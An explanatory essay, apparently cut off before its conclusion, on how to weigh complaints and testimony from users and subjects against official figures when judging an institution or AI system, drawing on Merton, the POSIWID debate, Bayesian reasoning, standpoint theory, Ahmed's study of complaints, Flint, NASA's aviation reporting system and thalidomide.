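# Using reports from users and subjects to judge whether an AI system or institution works as intended

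## What a system is for, what it does, and what a report can show

The people who run an institution or an AI system usually say what it is for, and the people who deal with it can say what it did to them. These accounts often disagree. For example, a benefits office promises to pay new claims within ten working days, and its monthly figures show that it nearly always does, yet claimants write in to complain that they waited six weeks. An auditor must decide how much weight to give the letters against the figures. The same problem arises with a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications.

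Here, a report is any statement by a user or subject about what a system or institution did, whether volunteered or requested. A user chooses to operate or consult the system, such as someone who asks a chatbot about a rash. A subject is a person the system acts on, whether or not they chose it or know about it. Claimants are subjects, and so is a job applicant whose form a program ranks before any human reads it.

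### Stated purpose and actual function

A system's stated purpose is what the people who run it say it is for. Its actual function is what it regularly does, including effects that nobody announced. For example, late payments are part of what an office does if they happen every January, but a single late payment is a mistake.

The sociologist Merton (1957) drew a similar distinction in *Manifest and Latent Functions*. He wanted to stop his colleagues from confusing the motives behind a practice with its consequences, since one can change without the other. He defined a manifest function as an intended, objective consequence that helps a specified unit, such as a person, group or society, to adjust or adapt. A latent function is a consequence of the same kind that is neither intended nor generally recognised. His best-known example is the Hopi rain ceremony. Meteorologists agree that it brings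 no rain, and an observer who stops there can only call it superstition. Merton suggested that the ceremony may strengthen a group's sense of unity by gathering its scattered members for a common activity.

He found the same oversight in industrial research. At Western Electric's Hawthorne works, investigators spent about two and a half years varying the lighting and measuring output. Output rose both in the groups whose lighting they changed and in the control group, where the lighting stayed the same. After this failure, they finally began to study how the experiment itself affected the workers' relations with one another and with the people in charge, and to keep a daily log of everything that happened in the test room.

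Merton complained that researchers who ask only whether a practice achieves its declared aim let the managers set the question. The benefits office can count the claims it pays within ten days without learning how a wait affects a family's ability to pay rent. Claimants know this effect, so their reports are one way for a latent consequence to become recognised. Reports can also reveal harms, as well as the helpful consequences that Merton's definitions cover.

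Merton's examples also suggest a limit to what reports can show. Someone who takes part in a rain ceremony would presumably talk about rain if asked what it was for. People report best on effects that they experience directly and can trace to the system, so an effect spread thinly over a whole group may go unreported. Some effects even suppress the reports that would reveal them. Merton mentions a propaganda campaign that stirs up patriotism but also makes many people reluctant to voice disagreement with official policy.

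### Whether the purpose of a system is what it does

Stafford Beer was a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. He wanted to eliminate the gap between purpose and function. He wrote that "the purpose of a system is what it does" in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*, and repeated it for decades. In *What is cybernetics?*, an address he had given in Valladolid, Beer (2002) defended the dictum as a bald fact and a better starting point than anyone's good intentions. He thought observers attribute purposes to systems rather than discover them there. Jose (2022), in *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or...*, quotes Beer's line that a good observer imputes the purpose from the system's actions.

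One of Beer's examples is close to a complaint. A car company moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults before the garage had fixed the old ones. For the company, he guessed, this was a system for tying up as little capital as possible in parts, but for him as a customer it was a system for not supplying them. He admitted that such interpretations could be absurd.

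Dash (2024), in *Systems*, takes the dictum further and recommends starting from the assumption that a system's outputs are exactly what somebody designed it to produce. Dash argues that the American bail system is working correctly when it keeps innocent people in dreadful conditions because they cannot pay, and that those who protest are "not filing a bug report". If every output is intended, no complaint can reveal a malfunction.

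In 2025 Scott Alexander attacked the dictum "the purpose of a system is what it does" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that a hospital that cures two thirds of its cancer patients is trying to cure all of them, and falls short because cancer is hard to cure. Similarly, New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but the city runs them to carry passengers. When he searched social media for the phrase, he found that people who applied it to a particular case almost always picked the effect they hated most and claimed the designers had intended it.

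Alexander answered his critics in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (short for "the purpose of a system is what it does"), where he proposed judging a claimed purpose by what it predicts. He argued that the hospital would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to raise its cure rate, but that its managers would reject a scheme to bring a rate of 70% back down to 66%. "Cure as many as possible" predicts what the hospital will do next and "cure two thirds" does not, so he saw no use in calling "cure two thirds" its purpose.

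Aashish Reddy gave the fullest defence of the dictum in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*. Reddy conceded the hospital example, because results are a poor guide to purpose when a problem is so hard that even a well-designed institution would often fail. But Reddy argued that the dictum does apply when an institution's own incentives produce the bad result and a different structure would change it. Senior civil servants may sincerely want rapid innovation, for example, but the civil service will still act cautiously if it rewards caution.

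Reddy first made this argument in a short comment on Alexander's post. Alexander answered that "purpose" and "goal" mean the same thing, and that we can already describe the civil service in plain English by saying that its goal is change and perverse incentives prevent it. In his essay, Reddy replied that goals belong to individuals, while purposes belong to systems. He argued that founders, directors and clerks want different things, and that an institution's purpose is not an average of their wishes. The two men agree about the civil service by this point, so their remaining disagreement is over the meaning of "purpose".

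Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, more usefully proposed asking whether the system would happily switch if it could do the good without the bad. The hospital plainly would. Alexander liked the test but thought it could be unclear whose answer counts as the system's. If a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive, the donors and junior staff might welcome the change, but the chief executive might not.

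Alexander has the stronger argument about motives. Bad results alone don't show whether the cause is malice, neglect or a shortage of money. The dictum is still useful as advice about where to begin, and as a reply to managers who answer evidence of failure by restating their aims. If the six-week waits are real and keep recurring, slow payment is part of what the benefits office does, and repeating the ten-day promise doesn't rebut that. The best evidence of why it pays slowly is what the managers do once somebody shows them an affordable remedy. Alexander accepts that a hidden purpose is worth considering when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, but he objects to treating a hidden purpose as the only explanation.

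### Kinds of report, and the claims inside them

Reports come about in different ways, and how a report came about affects what anyone can learn from it.

Volunteered complaints, collected in a log by the institution or an outside body, describe what mattered to the people who wrote them. They may raise issues that no official thought to ask about, but they come only from people with the time, confidence and anger to write.

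An incident report is a structured account of one harmful or nearly harmful event, filed so that others can learn from it. The person filing it uses a form to record the date, the sequence of events and possible contributing factors. This makes incident reports easy to compare, but it means each event has to be described using categories chosen beforehand.

In surveys and interviews, the questioners choose whom to ask and what to ask about. The main advantage is that they know how many people they asked and how many declined. But a survey about the courtesy of counter staff will not reveal a six-week wait unless it gives respondents a chance to mention it.

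Ratings take the least effort to give, so they are the most common reports, but they also contain the least detail. Nobody can tell from a rating of two stars out of five whether the money came late or the clerk was rude.

People also give accounts years later, in memoirs, to oral historians or before a public inquiry. By then they may no longer depend on the institution and can say what would once have been risky. They also know how things turned out. But memory fades and mixes with what others have said since.

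A report of any of these kinds may make up to three claims, and people tend to mix them together. For example, a claimant writes, "I applied on 3 March and got nothing until 14 April. They sit on claims to save money. They do it to everyone." She describes what happened to her, explains why it happened, and estimates how common it is. Her authority is different for each claim.

She could have the date wrong, or be lying, but hardly anyone is better placed to know what happened to her. She went through the wait herself and can produce a bank statement.

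Her explanation is weaker because the cause lies inside an office she has never entered. A missing document, a software fault, a vacancy in the post room and a deliberate go-slow would all look the same to her. To identify the cause, she would need to know what would have happened without it. She may have some evidence, such as a letter that gives a reason or a cousin who works there. Her explanation then deserves more weight, but only because of that evidence.

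She has almost no evidence of how common such waits are. She knows her own case and perhaps those of some friends, who probably live in the same district and deal with the same branch. If she has joined an online group for people with late payments, it can't show her how many people are paid on time. An adviser who handles two hundred claims a year can tell her more, and the office, which records every claim, can tell her much more still if it counts the right thing.

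Suppose an office measures waiting time from the day a file is complete, while a claimant, in her letter, counts from the day she applied. Her account then includes a month of requests for further documents that the office's figures omit. Both are accurate. Her letter shows what the official figure leaves out, but not how many others waited as she did.

The reliability of testimony varies by subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes Elizabeth Fricker's objection that testimony is not a single kind of thing with one degree of reliability. For example, your friends are very reliable about which music they like but may be much less reliable about politics. The claimant's letter shows that reliability can vary this way within three sentences from one honest person.

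### How far a report should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a fault than if there is none. Suppose the fault is that the office regularly pays late, and experience with similar offices suggests that 5% of them do. Suppose also that a letter like the claimant's is four times as likely to arrive if the office has the fault.

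If 50 of 1,000 such offices have the fault, and the auditor receives a letter of this sort from 40% of the faulty offices and 10% of the sound ones, then 20 letters come from faulty offices and 95 from the 950 sound ones. The chance that a given letter comes from a faulty office is therefore 20 in 115, or about 17%. Using odds is faster. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 19, and a faulty office is four times as likely as a sound one to produce a letter, so the odds become 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23.

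The office is still probably sound, but the stamp has more than tripled the probability that it isn't, to seventeen per cent. That may well justify pulling fifty files to check the dates.

A second, independent letter multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 19, or 46%. A third would bring them to 64 to 19, or 77%. Independent here means that, given the true state of the office, the arrival of the first letter makes the second neither more nor less likely. A letter copied from the first by someone who hadn't waited for anything is not independent. It would have arrived whether or not the office was at fault, so its ratio is one and the probability stays at 17%.

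Many real cases fall in between. Two claimants may both have read the same newspaper story and interpreted their own experience in light of it. If that cuts the second letter's ratio to 1.5, the probability rises only to 24%. Honest letters may not be independent either. If a bank's computers failed for a week, two strangers could each write a truthful letter about a late payment, and together the letters would be evidence of that one failure.

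The weak point of the method is the likelihood ratio of four, which is usually a guess. With a ratio of two, the first letter raises the probability from 5% to less than 10%; with a ratio of ten, it raises it to 34%. The ratio depends mainly on how often such letters arrive when nothing is wrong. An office with a hundred thousand claimants will receive a few furious letters however well it runs, so the arrival of one is almost no evidence of a fault. A letter is much stronger evidence if it gives dates that an auditor can check and describes a delay that a sound office would hardly ever cause. Estimating the rate of late payment from a count of letters also requires some idea of how many late-paid claimants never wrote, and an absence of letters is evidence that the office works only if such people would have written.

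### Whether a hearer needs reasons to believe

So far the auditor has treated the letters like thermometer readings, asking how often they are wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether we have to check people's reliability this way before believing them. Hume, in his essay on miracles, held that we trust witnesses only because we have found that their reports usually match the facts, and that we should trust them less when they contradict each other, are few, or have a stake in what they say. Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense*, first published in 1764, answered that we are born disposed to believe what people tell us. If trust came from experience, he argued, it would grow with experience. Instead, as *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes his view, children trust without limit and learn to resist this disposition as they grow up.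 C. A. J. Coady, the best-known modern defender of Reid's side, treats testimony as a source of knowledge in its own right, in many respects on a par with perception and memory, according to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*. His main argument is that we cannot carry out Hume's check, because to confirm what Alice said I generally have to rely on Bill, and few of us have time to verify much for ourselves. Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, that a right to believe people until some reason for doubt turns up would justify believing any anonymous blogger. Both sides accept that we learn from what others tell us, but they disagree about how and when, as Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony*.

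For someone reading complaints, the two views differ less in practice than they seem to. Reid's followers would believe a complaint only until there is a reason to doubt it, and the office's figures already give the auditor one to examine. The disagreement matters most when there are no figures and no second witness. Hume's followers would then require the claimant to show that she is reliable, while Reid's would require the office to show that she is not.

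Hume argued that unusual facts need stronger testimony, but this rule can lead people to reject true reports. In his own example, an Indian prince refused to believe the first accounts of frost, and Hume thought the prince had reasoned justly. A manager who has never waited for a benefit payment is in much the same position, and may think a six-week delay so unlikely that no reasonable number of letters will change their mind.

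### Four views of the weight that reports deserve

People who work with reports hold four broad views about how much weight to give them. The first is that the people an institution acts on know best what it does to them, and that others should believe them unless there is good reason not to. The second is that reports can justify an investigation but cannot establish a cause or a rate. Many historians hold a third view, that how to interpret testimony depends on who asked the questions, what the speaker had to fear or gain, and how much time had passed. The fourth is that measured outcomes outweigh reports, so if the letters disagree with a sound count of payment dates, people should trust the count.

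## The case for trusting the people an institution acts on

Some people think that subjects know best what an institution does to them because subjects deal with it directly. Designers write rules for the cases they can imagine. A benefits form with one box for an address works for nearly everyone. The official who designed it may never hear of the woman who spends alternate weeks in a hostel and at her sister's flat, but she finds the fault the first time she tries to fill it in.

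Subjects also suffer when they misjudge the institution. A claimant who wrongly believes that payments arrive on time may miss her rent, while an official with the same belief loses nothing that month. The claimant therefore has a strong reason to find out how the office really works, including which letters she needs to send twice.

Subjects also see how staff treat people they have no need to impress. Officials are more careful around ministers, inspectors and journalists than around claimants. In 1986 the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins made a related observation about Black women who worked as domestic servants for white American families. They were close enough to see how powerful people lived in private, but they could never belong to the household. Collins called someone in this position an "outsider within", and thought that Black women in universities often saw their own disciplines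 from a similar position.

Subjects can still be wrong, so a careful defender of this view claims only that a subject's account should be accepted until someone gives a good reason to doubt it. The institution's denial is a poor reason by itself, because the people issuing it have usually seen less of how the subject was treated and have more to lose by admitting a fault.

### Standpoint theory

Feminist scholars developed these observations into standpoint theory, which grew out of Marxism and the women's liberation movement (Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, 2022). One of its founders, Nancy Hartsock, argued that powerful people structure the social world in ways that harm the powerless. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege* points out that this could mean either that institutions favour the powerful or that the powerful have an unfair share in shaping how everyone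 understands society. An example of the second is a benefits office whose managers decide when a file counts as "complete", because anyone who reads the official waiting times adopts the managers' definition.

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, separates several claims within the theory that people often treat as one. The first is the situated knowledge thesis, that a person's social position affects what she experiences and therefore what she can know. Someone who is used to sexism may spot it in a meeting where a colleague notices nothing. By itself, this thesis means only that different positions reveal different things, and a manager's position reveals some things too.

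The epistemic advantage thesis goes further, claiming that disadvantaged people tend to be better placed to know certain facts, chiefly about how their own disadvantage works. Toole explains "better placed" with a familiar puzzle about disagreement. Two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. How much each should doubt her own answer depends on whether the other has the same evidence and is equally competent in using it. Toole argues that on some questions a disadvantaged person is better placed than others because she has more evidence or has developed better habits for interpreting it. For example, someone who lives with a disability may know better how to make a city block accessible than a planner without disabilities who was hired to do it.

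Standpoint theorists hold that a standpoint takes work to achieve. Alison Wylie describes it as a critical awareness of how social position and power affect what people know. People reach it through consciousness-raising, in which they compare their experiences and ask what explains them. A woman may notice that her manager ignores her, but she needs to talk to others to learn that he ignores most of the women in the department and that this affects whose complaints he believes. Sandra Harding argued that starting inquiry from marginal lives leads people to question the concepts scientists ordinarily use and produces "less partial and distorted" knowledge.

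The advantage thesis supports believing a claimant's complaint about how long she waited, even if she has never thought about the politics of welfare. But the theorists themselves say she would have to investigate, probably with other people, to become an authority on why she waited.

Theorists disagree about who can achieve a standpoint. Sharon Crasnow has written that being marginalised is necessary but not sufficient, while Maureen Linker thinks it is neither. Critics object that evidence should be open to everyone, and they doubt that one group could have privileged access to it. Toole answers by comparing consciousness-raising to the training that makes someone an expert. A manager can come to share a standpoint that began with the people under him through consciousness-raising, much as a trainee mechanic learns to hear what is wrong with an engine. He will still lack their daily experience,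 and Toole accepts that only marginalised people get the advantages of that experience.

### What complainers learned about their universities

Sara Ahmed's *Complaint!* (2021) follows complaints through universities from the point of view of the people who made them. As a professor, Ahmed had supported PhD students in a collective complaint about sexual harassment. She resigned in 2016 because, she said, her university had failed to address harassment as an institutional problem.

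Ahmed then gathered testimony over twenty months, according to the Sydney Review of Books. She interviewed forty students, academics, researchers and administrators who had been involved in a formal complaint, including some who withdrew, and received eighteen written statements (Nguyen, 2022, *Book Review*). She took a list of questions to her first interview but abandoned it because the stories were too messy to fit. Instead, she explains in the blog post *Why complain?*, she asked people to describe what had led them to consider complaining and what happened when they did.

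A university's complaints procedure usually looks like a flow chart, with straight lines and arrows. In her lecture *Complaint as Feminist Pedagogy* (2021), Ahmed says that a drawing from the complainer's side would look more like a tangle. One lecturer returning from long-term sick leave needed more time to do her work. She pursued the matter through about four channels at once, including occupational health and her union. The people she dealt with didn't talk to each other, so she had to make the same complaint to each of them. She said the process produced a lot of paperwork but changed nothing.

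Universities could also use the rules to end a complaint. One academic had to keep pressing her university to investigate within its own time limit, or it would have dropped her complaints under the same procedure. Other complaints failed because people sent in the wrong form or missed a deadline. *Why complain?* describes a group of staff who wanted to complain about discrimination in promotions but had to meet human resources one at a time. In another case, staff complained about a culture of sexual harassment, and the investigators' report blamed a single "rogue" colleague. According to one person who testified, the university encouraged him to retire and considered the matter closed.

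Colleagues stopped many complaints before senior managers had to. In *How the Culture of the University Covers Up Abuse*, an extract from the book, a lecturer describes how a colleague swore at her for disagreeing with an external examiner, who turned out to be a close friend of his. Her head of school told her that the colleague was the school's "naughty uncle" and that she should let it go. Official commitments to inclusion did not always help. In Red Pepper's *Can't complain*, Ahmed described the experience of Kay Inckle, a disability scholar who uses a wheelchair. Her university gave her a room that she could reach only by stairs, and an equality officer suggested that she go down them on her bottom.

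Ahmed argues that complaining teaches people how an institution works. A master's student went to her course convenor about a professor who swore at students and ridiculed feminist views in class. The convenor said she heard many such complaints every year, and the student was then warned that the professor was an important man. She had set out to alert the university to a problem and discovered that staff already knew about it. People who never complain have little occasion to learn this. A complaints procedure is officially meant to put things right, and people who have been through one are well placed to say what else it does.

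The Australian Book Review notes that Ahmed doesn't claim her sample is representative. A student whose university resolved her complaint quickly would have had less reason to seek an interview, and the professors and managers in these stories don't get to tell their side. So the interviews can't show what proportion of complaints universities bury. They do show ways a procedure can fail that no flow chart would reveal, and a few detailed cases are enough for that if they are true.

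Ahmed's explanations are less secure. She suggests the junior lecturer who warned the student may have been protecting her own career, since she would one day need the professor's support for promotion. That is plausible, but the student could observe only the warning.

In *No is Not a Lonely Utterance*, written for a wider audience, Ahmed (2025) connects the university interviews to cases made public by courts, whistle-blowers and journalists. She begins with Grenfell Tower in London, where a fire killed seventy-two people in 2017. Residents had complained about fire safety long before the fire. One of them, Edward Daffarn, made seven complaints and said he was stigmatised as a troublemaker. Residents of a Southwark tower block had also raised concerns about missing alarms and sprinklers before a fire killed six people there in 2009.

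She calls complaints "missing data" because people who complain gather information about an institution, most of which the institution never reveals. She also observes that people who can already get into a building don't have to complain about access. The people with the most to report are therefore often the ones the institution serves worst, and she thinks they are also the most likely to get a reputation for making trouble.

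Grenfell is strong evidence that residents can know about a deadly danger that the people in charge dismiss. It is weaker evidence of how often such warnings are right, because the case became famous through the disaster. A landlord judging the next such complaint would want to know how often similar complaints are accurate, including in buildings that never burn. Ahmed accepts that people can use complaints in problematic ways, and she doesn't tell her readers to always complain.

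### Whether victims are reliable witnesses

In *Should Political Philosophers Attend to Victim Testimony?*, the philosopher Ane Engelstad makes a more general case for listening to victims, by which she means anyone subjected to oppressive social structures. She finds the moral argument that ignoring victims wrongs them too weak to persuade philosophers by itself, because philosophers who would reach the same theories without listening could say that their ignorance had done no harm.

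So she relies on an argument about knowledge. People who don't suffer an injustice often find it hard to see, while its victims see it more easily, so anyone who wants to know about injustice must attend to what victims say. If an arrangement suits people, they have no experiences that prompt them to question it. They may also lack the words to describe what is wrong with it. Sexual harassment existed long before it had a name, and without one it was hard to single out as a wrong. Victims have more reason to develop such concepts because they need to discuss their shared problems.

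A critic can object that victims are unreliable. They may have absorbed the prejudices of their society, and Engelstad cites evidence from the psychologist John Jost that as many as 40 to 50% of people in disadvantaged groups show implicit bias against their own group. Long mistreatment can also disorient people so much that they struggle to recognise it. Some tone down their testimony because they expect their audience not to understand. Prejudiced listeners may give even a full account less credit than it deserves, which Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

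Engelstad replies that victims can overcome much of this together. When they compare experiences, they may find that what one of them had put down to bad luck is part of a pattern. A group that wants to change its situation also has good reason to examine its own analysis critically, because a wrong diagnosis would waste its efforts. Speaking as a group is also safer. In her account, experience is the starting point for a collective investigation and does not automatically give anyone knowledge.

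Having people agree on an account as a group is a good answer to the worry that individuals misread their own experience, but it has drawbacks. People who have spent months agreeing on an account no longer give independent testimony. Campaigners also have less reason to correct an exaggeration that helps them than a mistake that would make them fail. An auditor would do best to obtain both the group's later analysis and individual accounts written before the group first met.

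Engelstad also answers the objection that reports of particular injustices can't help anyone work out what justice is. Critics of John Rawls, the most influential modern theorist of justice, complained that he had overlooked injustice within the family, such as domestic violence. They discovered this by examining actual inequalities between men and women, and Engelstad argues that more armchair philosophy would not have revealed it. An institution's standards can also overlook an injustice, and studying the institution's own figures won't reveal the omission.

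### Whether outsiders can know as much

Lidal Dror, another philosopher, agrees that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression. But he attributes this to their having more relevant experience and a stronger motive to understand it, both of which he thinks others can partly acquire. A housing official, for example, could spend a year in the waiting room, read several hundred case files and care a great deal about what she found. Dror denies that the oppressed have knowledge that others could not in principle gain, except on some matters that depend on how an experience feels. Their advantage also isn't guaranteed. Toole reports Dror's point that marginalised people can be especially in the grip of an ideology that works against them, or can have motives for not seeing their situation clearly.

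If Dror is right, people deserve trust because of their experience and motive, and belonging to a group is only a rough guide to who has them. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a Cardiff University blog post on how such considerations should guide inquiry, gives reasons to seek out evidence from oppressed people, but not to defer to them fully. It accepts that social position can stand in for advantages we can't observe. An auditor reviewing complaints can often observe those advantages. A claimant who has dealt with the office for ten years and kept every letter deserves more weight than one who rang it once. On some questions, a welfare adviser who has never claimed benefits may know more than either.

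Toole can accept most of this, since she holds that outsiders can achieve a standpoint. Walter and Mossner (2026) resist it in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, arguing that some of what marginalised people learn about oppression is fundamentally emotional and therefore in principle inaccessible to dominant groups. Even if they are right, this would add little to a complainer's authority about causes or numbers. An auditor who can't feel a claimant's dread of opening the office's letters can still learn from her that she dreads them, and he doesn't need to feel that dread to count late payments.

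### Who gets to speak for the rest

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but criticises how people put it into practice, by deferring to whoever in the room belongs to the relevant group. A journalist once offered him a story she was giving up because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor community she had in mind. He writes that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

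Schooling, immigration law and prison all help determine who reaches a newsroom or a university, and the people who get there differ systematically from those who don't. Táíwò's parents entered the United States under a law that favoured skilled workers. He compares the roughly 112,000 Nigerian-Americans with advanced degrees with the 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. A professor whom colleagues treat as a spokesman for Nigerians may know very little about such poverty. Táíwò argues that deferring to such spokesmen encourages "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources.

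Institutions that consult their subjects also risk hearing from an unrepresentative group. A claimant who sits on a benefits office's user panel can probably attend daytime meetings, write clearly and get on with officials. Her account of her own payments is as reliable as anyone's, but it doesn't show how homeless claimants fare, and a manager may assume that it does.

Standpoint theorists can reply that they never recommended such deference. They hold that a standpoint takes collective effort, so nobody acquires one simply by belonging to a group. Táíwò largely agrees, and in Jacobin's account he objects that deference betrays the spirit of the original theory. He also grants that deferring is often better than the practice it replaced, since the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else in the room. But he would rather create new settings where the people most affected can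 work with others who have the skills and equipment they need.

Táíwò gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which began taking its water from the Flint River in April 2014. A month later, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and had an alarming smell. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. Táíwò says the agency later produced a doctored report that kept the lead figures within federal limits by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents worked with outside scientists who had laboratories, and gave their neighbours sampling kits. The tests discredited the agency's report.

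The Flint residents were right about what came out of their taps, and officials had no good reason to dismiss them. Neither Dror's nor Táíwò's argument counts against believing people about how they have been treated. People have less authority about causes. The state of the water gave residents grounds for suspicion, but lead has no colour or smell, so they needed a laboratory to identify it. Anyone who has investigated a cause, whether a subject or an outsider, deserves more trust about it than a subject who has only suffered the effect. A single subject has almost no special authority on how common a problem is. A family in Flint could describe the water in its own kitchen, but residents had to collect samples from other people's homes to learn how far the contamination had spread.

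## The case for treating reports as signals to investigate

Flint residents' complaints about their water were reason to test it, even without proof that it contained lead. Likewise, people who run reporting systems in aviation and medicine treat a pattern in reports, or occasionally one striking report, as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate.

On this view, a report can be valuable even if it describes an unusual case. An auditor needs a random sample to learn what share of claimants a benefits office pays late. But the auditor can learn from a single letter that the form has no space for a second address, because anyone can check the form.

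How convincing a report must be to justify an inspection depends on what the inspection costs and what an undetected fault would cost. Suppose an inspection costs £1,000 and would catch any fault, while an undetected fault costs £200,000. The inspection is then worth paying for whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The auditor's estimate after one letter was 17%, far above that threshold.

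### The near miss before TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in a storm. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The pilots realised this only after landing, according to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on confidential reporting. They reported it through their company's new internal reporting programme, and United warned all its pilots.

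TWA's pilots never received the warning. Accounts differ on whether the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the incident as shared only within the company, while slides from NASA (2017) state that the FAA was told. Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system that NASA later set up, said in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, that United had informed the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information". In either case, there was no way to get the warning to other airlines.

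United's report couldn't show how often crews misread that approach, but anyone could compare the chart with the controllers' wording without knowing that. Controllers now tell crews which altitude to maintain before clearing them for an approach, and AOPA partly credits the reporting system for this change.

### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA launched its own reporting programme in May 1975 and promised to waive penalties for most people who reported promptly. Pilots were still wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. Connell says the programme received no reports in its first six months, and that the pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive them.

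The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers wanted better evidence about human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, or ASRS, opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for most of it, but NASA receives the reports.

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which he wrote as the system's director, Reynard distinguishes two protections for people who report. The first, "use immunity", means that the FAA will not use a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. The second, "transactional immunity", protects the reporter from a penalty even if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. Reynard thinks a reporting system might work without the second protection but could not work without the first.

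When a controller notices that a pilot has strayed from her assigned altitude, the FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove that she reported the mistake to NASA within ten days. The mistake must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that she was unfit to fly. She must also have had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979 after a dispute, and Reynard believes that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system.

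Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA forwards those reports to the responsible authorities with the names still attached.

### From a report to an alert

Two analysts, usually with long experience in flying, air traffic control or aircraft maintenance, read each report within five working days. They may call the reporter to clarify something. They then remove anything that could identify a person or company, often replacing airport names with "ZZZ". NASA sends the top strip of the form back to the reporter as proof of filing, and later destroys the original report.

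The analysts may not contact anyone else to check the story. If a report describes a hazard, they can look for similar reports in the database and send an alert to an organisation with the authority to investigate, such as an airport, a manufacturer or an FAA office. NASA can't order the organisation to act. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

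In 2023 one alert reported that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop a plane flies while it waits. An FAA office compared the charts, confirmed the discrepancy and promised to correct them by October. In another case, pilots reported that mirrors at an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert were reflecting blinding light into their cockpits. After NASA issued an alert, which also reached the state's energy commission, the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors and the complaints subsided.

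In Connell and Doyle's (2013) breakdown of responses to alerts between 1999 and 2012, the recipient had taken action because of the alert in 27% of cases and had started but not finished in another 11%. Recipients disputed the facts in 19% of cases and found too little information to act on in 10%. Some of the disputed reports were probably wrong, since nobody had verified them. But the recipient was often responsible for the supposed hazard, so its denial doesn't prove that the report was wrong.

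Nobody can count the crashes these alerts prevented. Reynard concedes that "it is impossible to document a non-event", but still thinks it reasonable to say the system has saved lives. The corrected charts and moved mirrors are better evidence, because they show that people found and fixed real hazards after reading reports.

### Why the number of reports does not give a rate

NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, though people sometimes treat them as one. The FAA generally advises against using them to measure trends or to compare how common different problems are. It recommends using them to identify hazards that deserve further analysis.

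The number of reports depends on people's opportunity and incentive to report, as well as on how many incidents occur. NASA introduced special forms for cabin crew and maintenance workers in 1997. The number of incidents in its database with a report from cabin crew rose from 61 that year to 388 in 1998, according to Connell in *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, though cabins had not become six times as dangerous. Controllers have historically reported less than pilots. Connell attributes this to different disciplinary rules, which make the FAA's offer of immunity worth less to controllers.

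The details in a report can also be wrong. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far their plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data, the FAA notes, and people who have broken a rule may describe events in a way that reduces their blame. An investigator looking into a particular flight can allow for both problems. NASA tried to measure rates separately by surveying pilots, but a National Academies committee advised against using the survey's public data to estimate rates because of the flaws it found in the survey.

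### Thalidomide and the Yellow Card

Drug regulators arrived at a similar approach after the thalidomide disaster. A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries later prescribed it for morning sickness. In December 1961 *The Lancet* published a letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies are born with abnormalities, but that he had recently seen multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He asked whether other doctors had seen the same.

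McBride's 20% came from one doctor's patients and could not be used to estimate the risk to pregnant women in general. But the limb defects that thalidomide caused were otherwise so rare that even a few cases among babies whose mothers had taken the same drug were hard to explain as coincidence. Such cases therefore had a very high likelihood ratio. Heart attacks among elderly patients would have had a much lower one, because many elderly people have heart attacks whatever drugs they take.

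The case against thalidomide did not depend on McBride's word. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had reached the same suspicion independently, and the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in late November, before McBride's letter appeared. In 1993 an Australian tribunal struck McBride off the medical register for falsifying research on a different drug, but his warning about thalidomide was correct, and other people had checked it.

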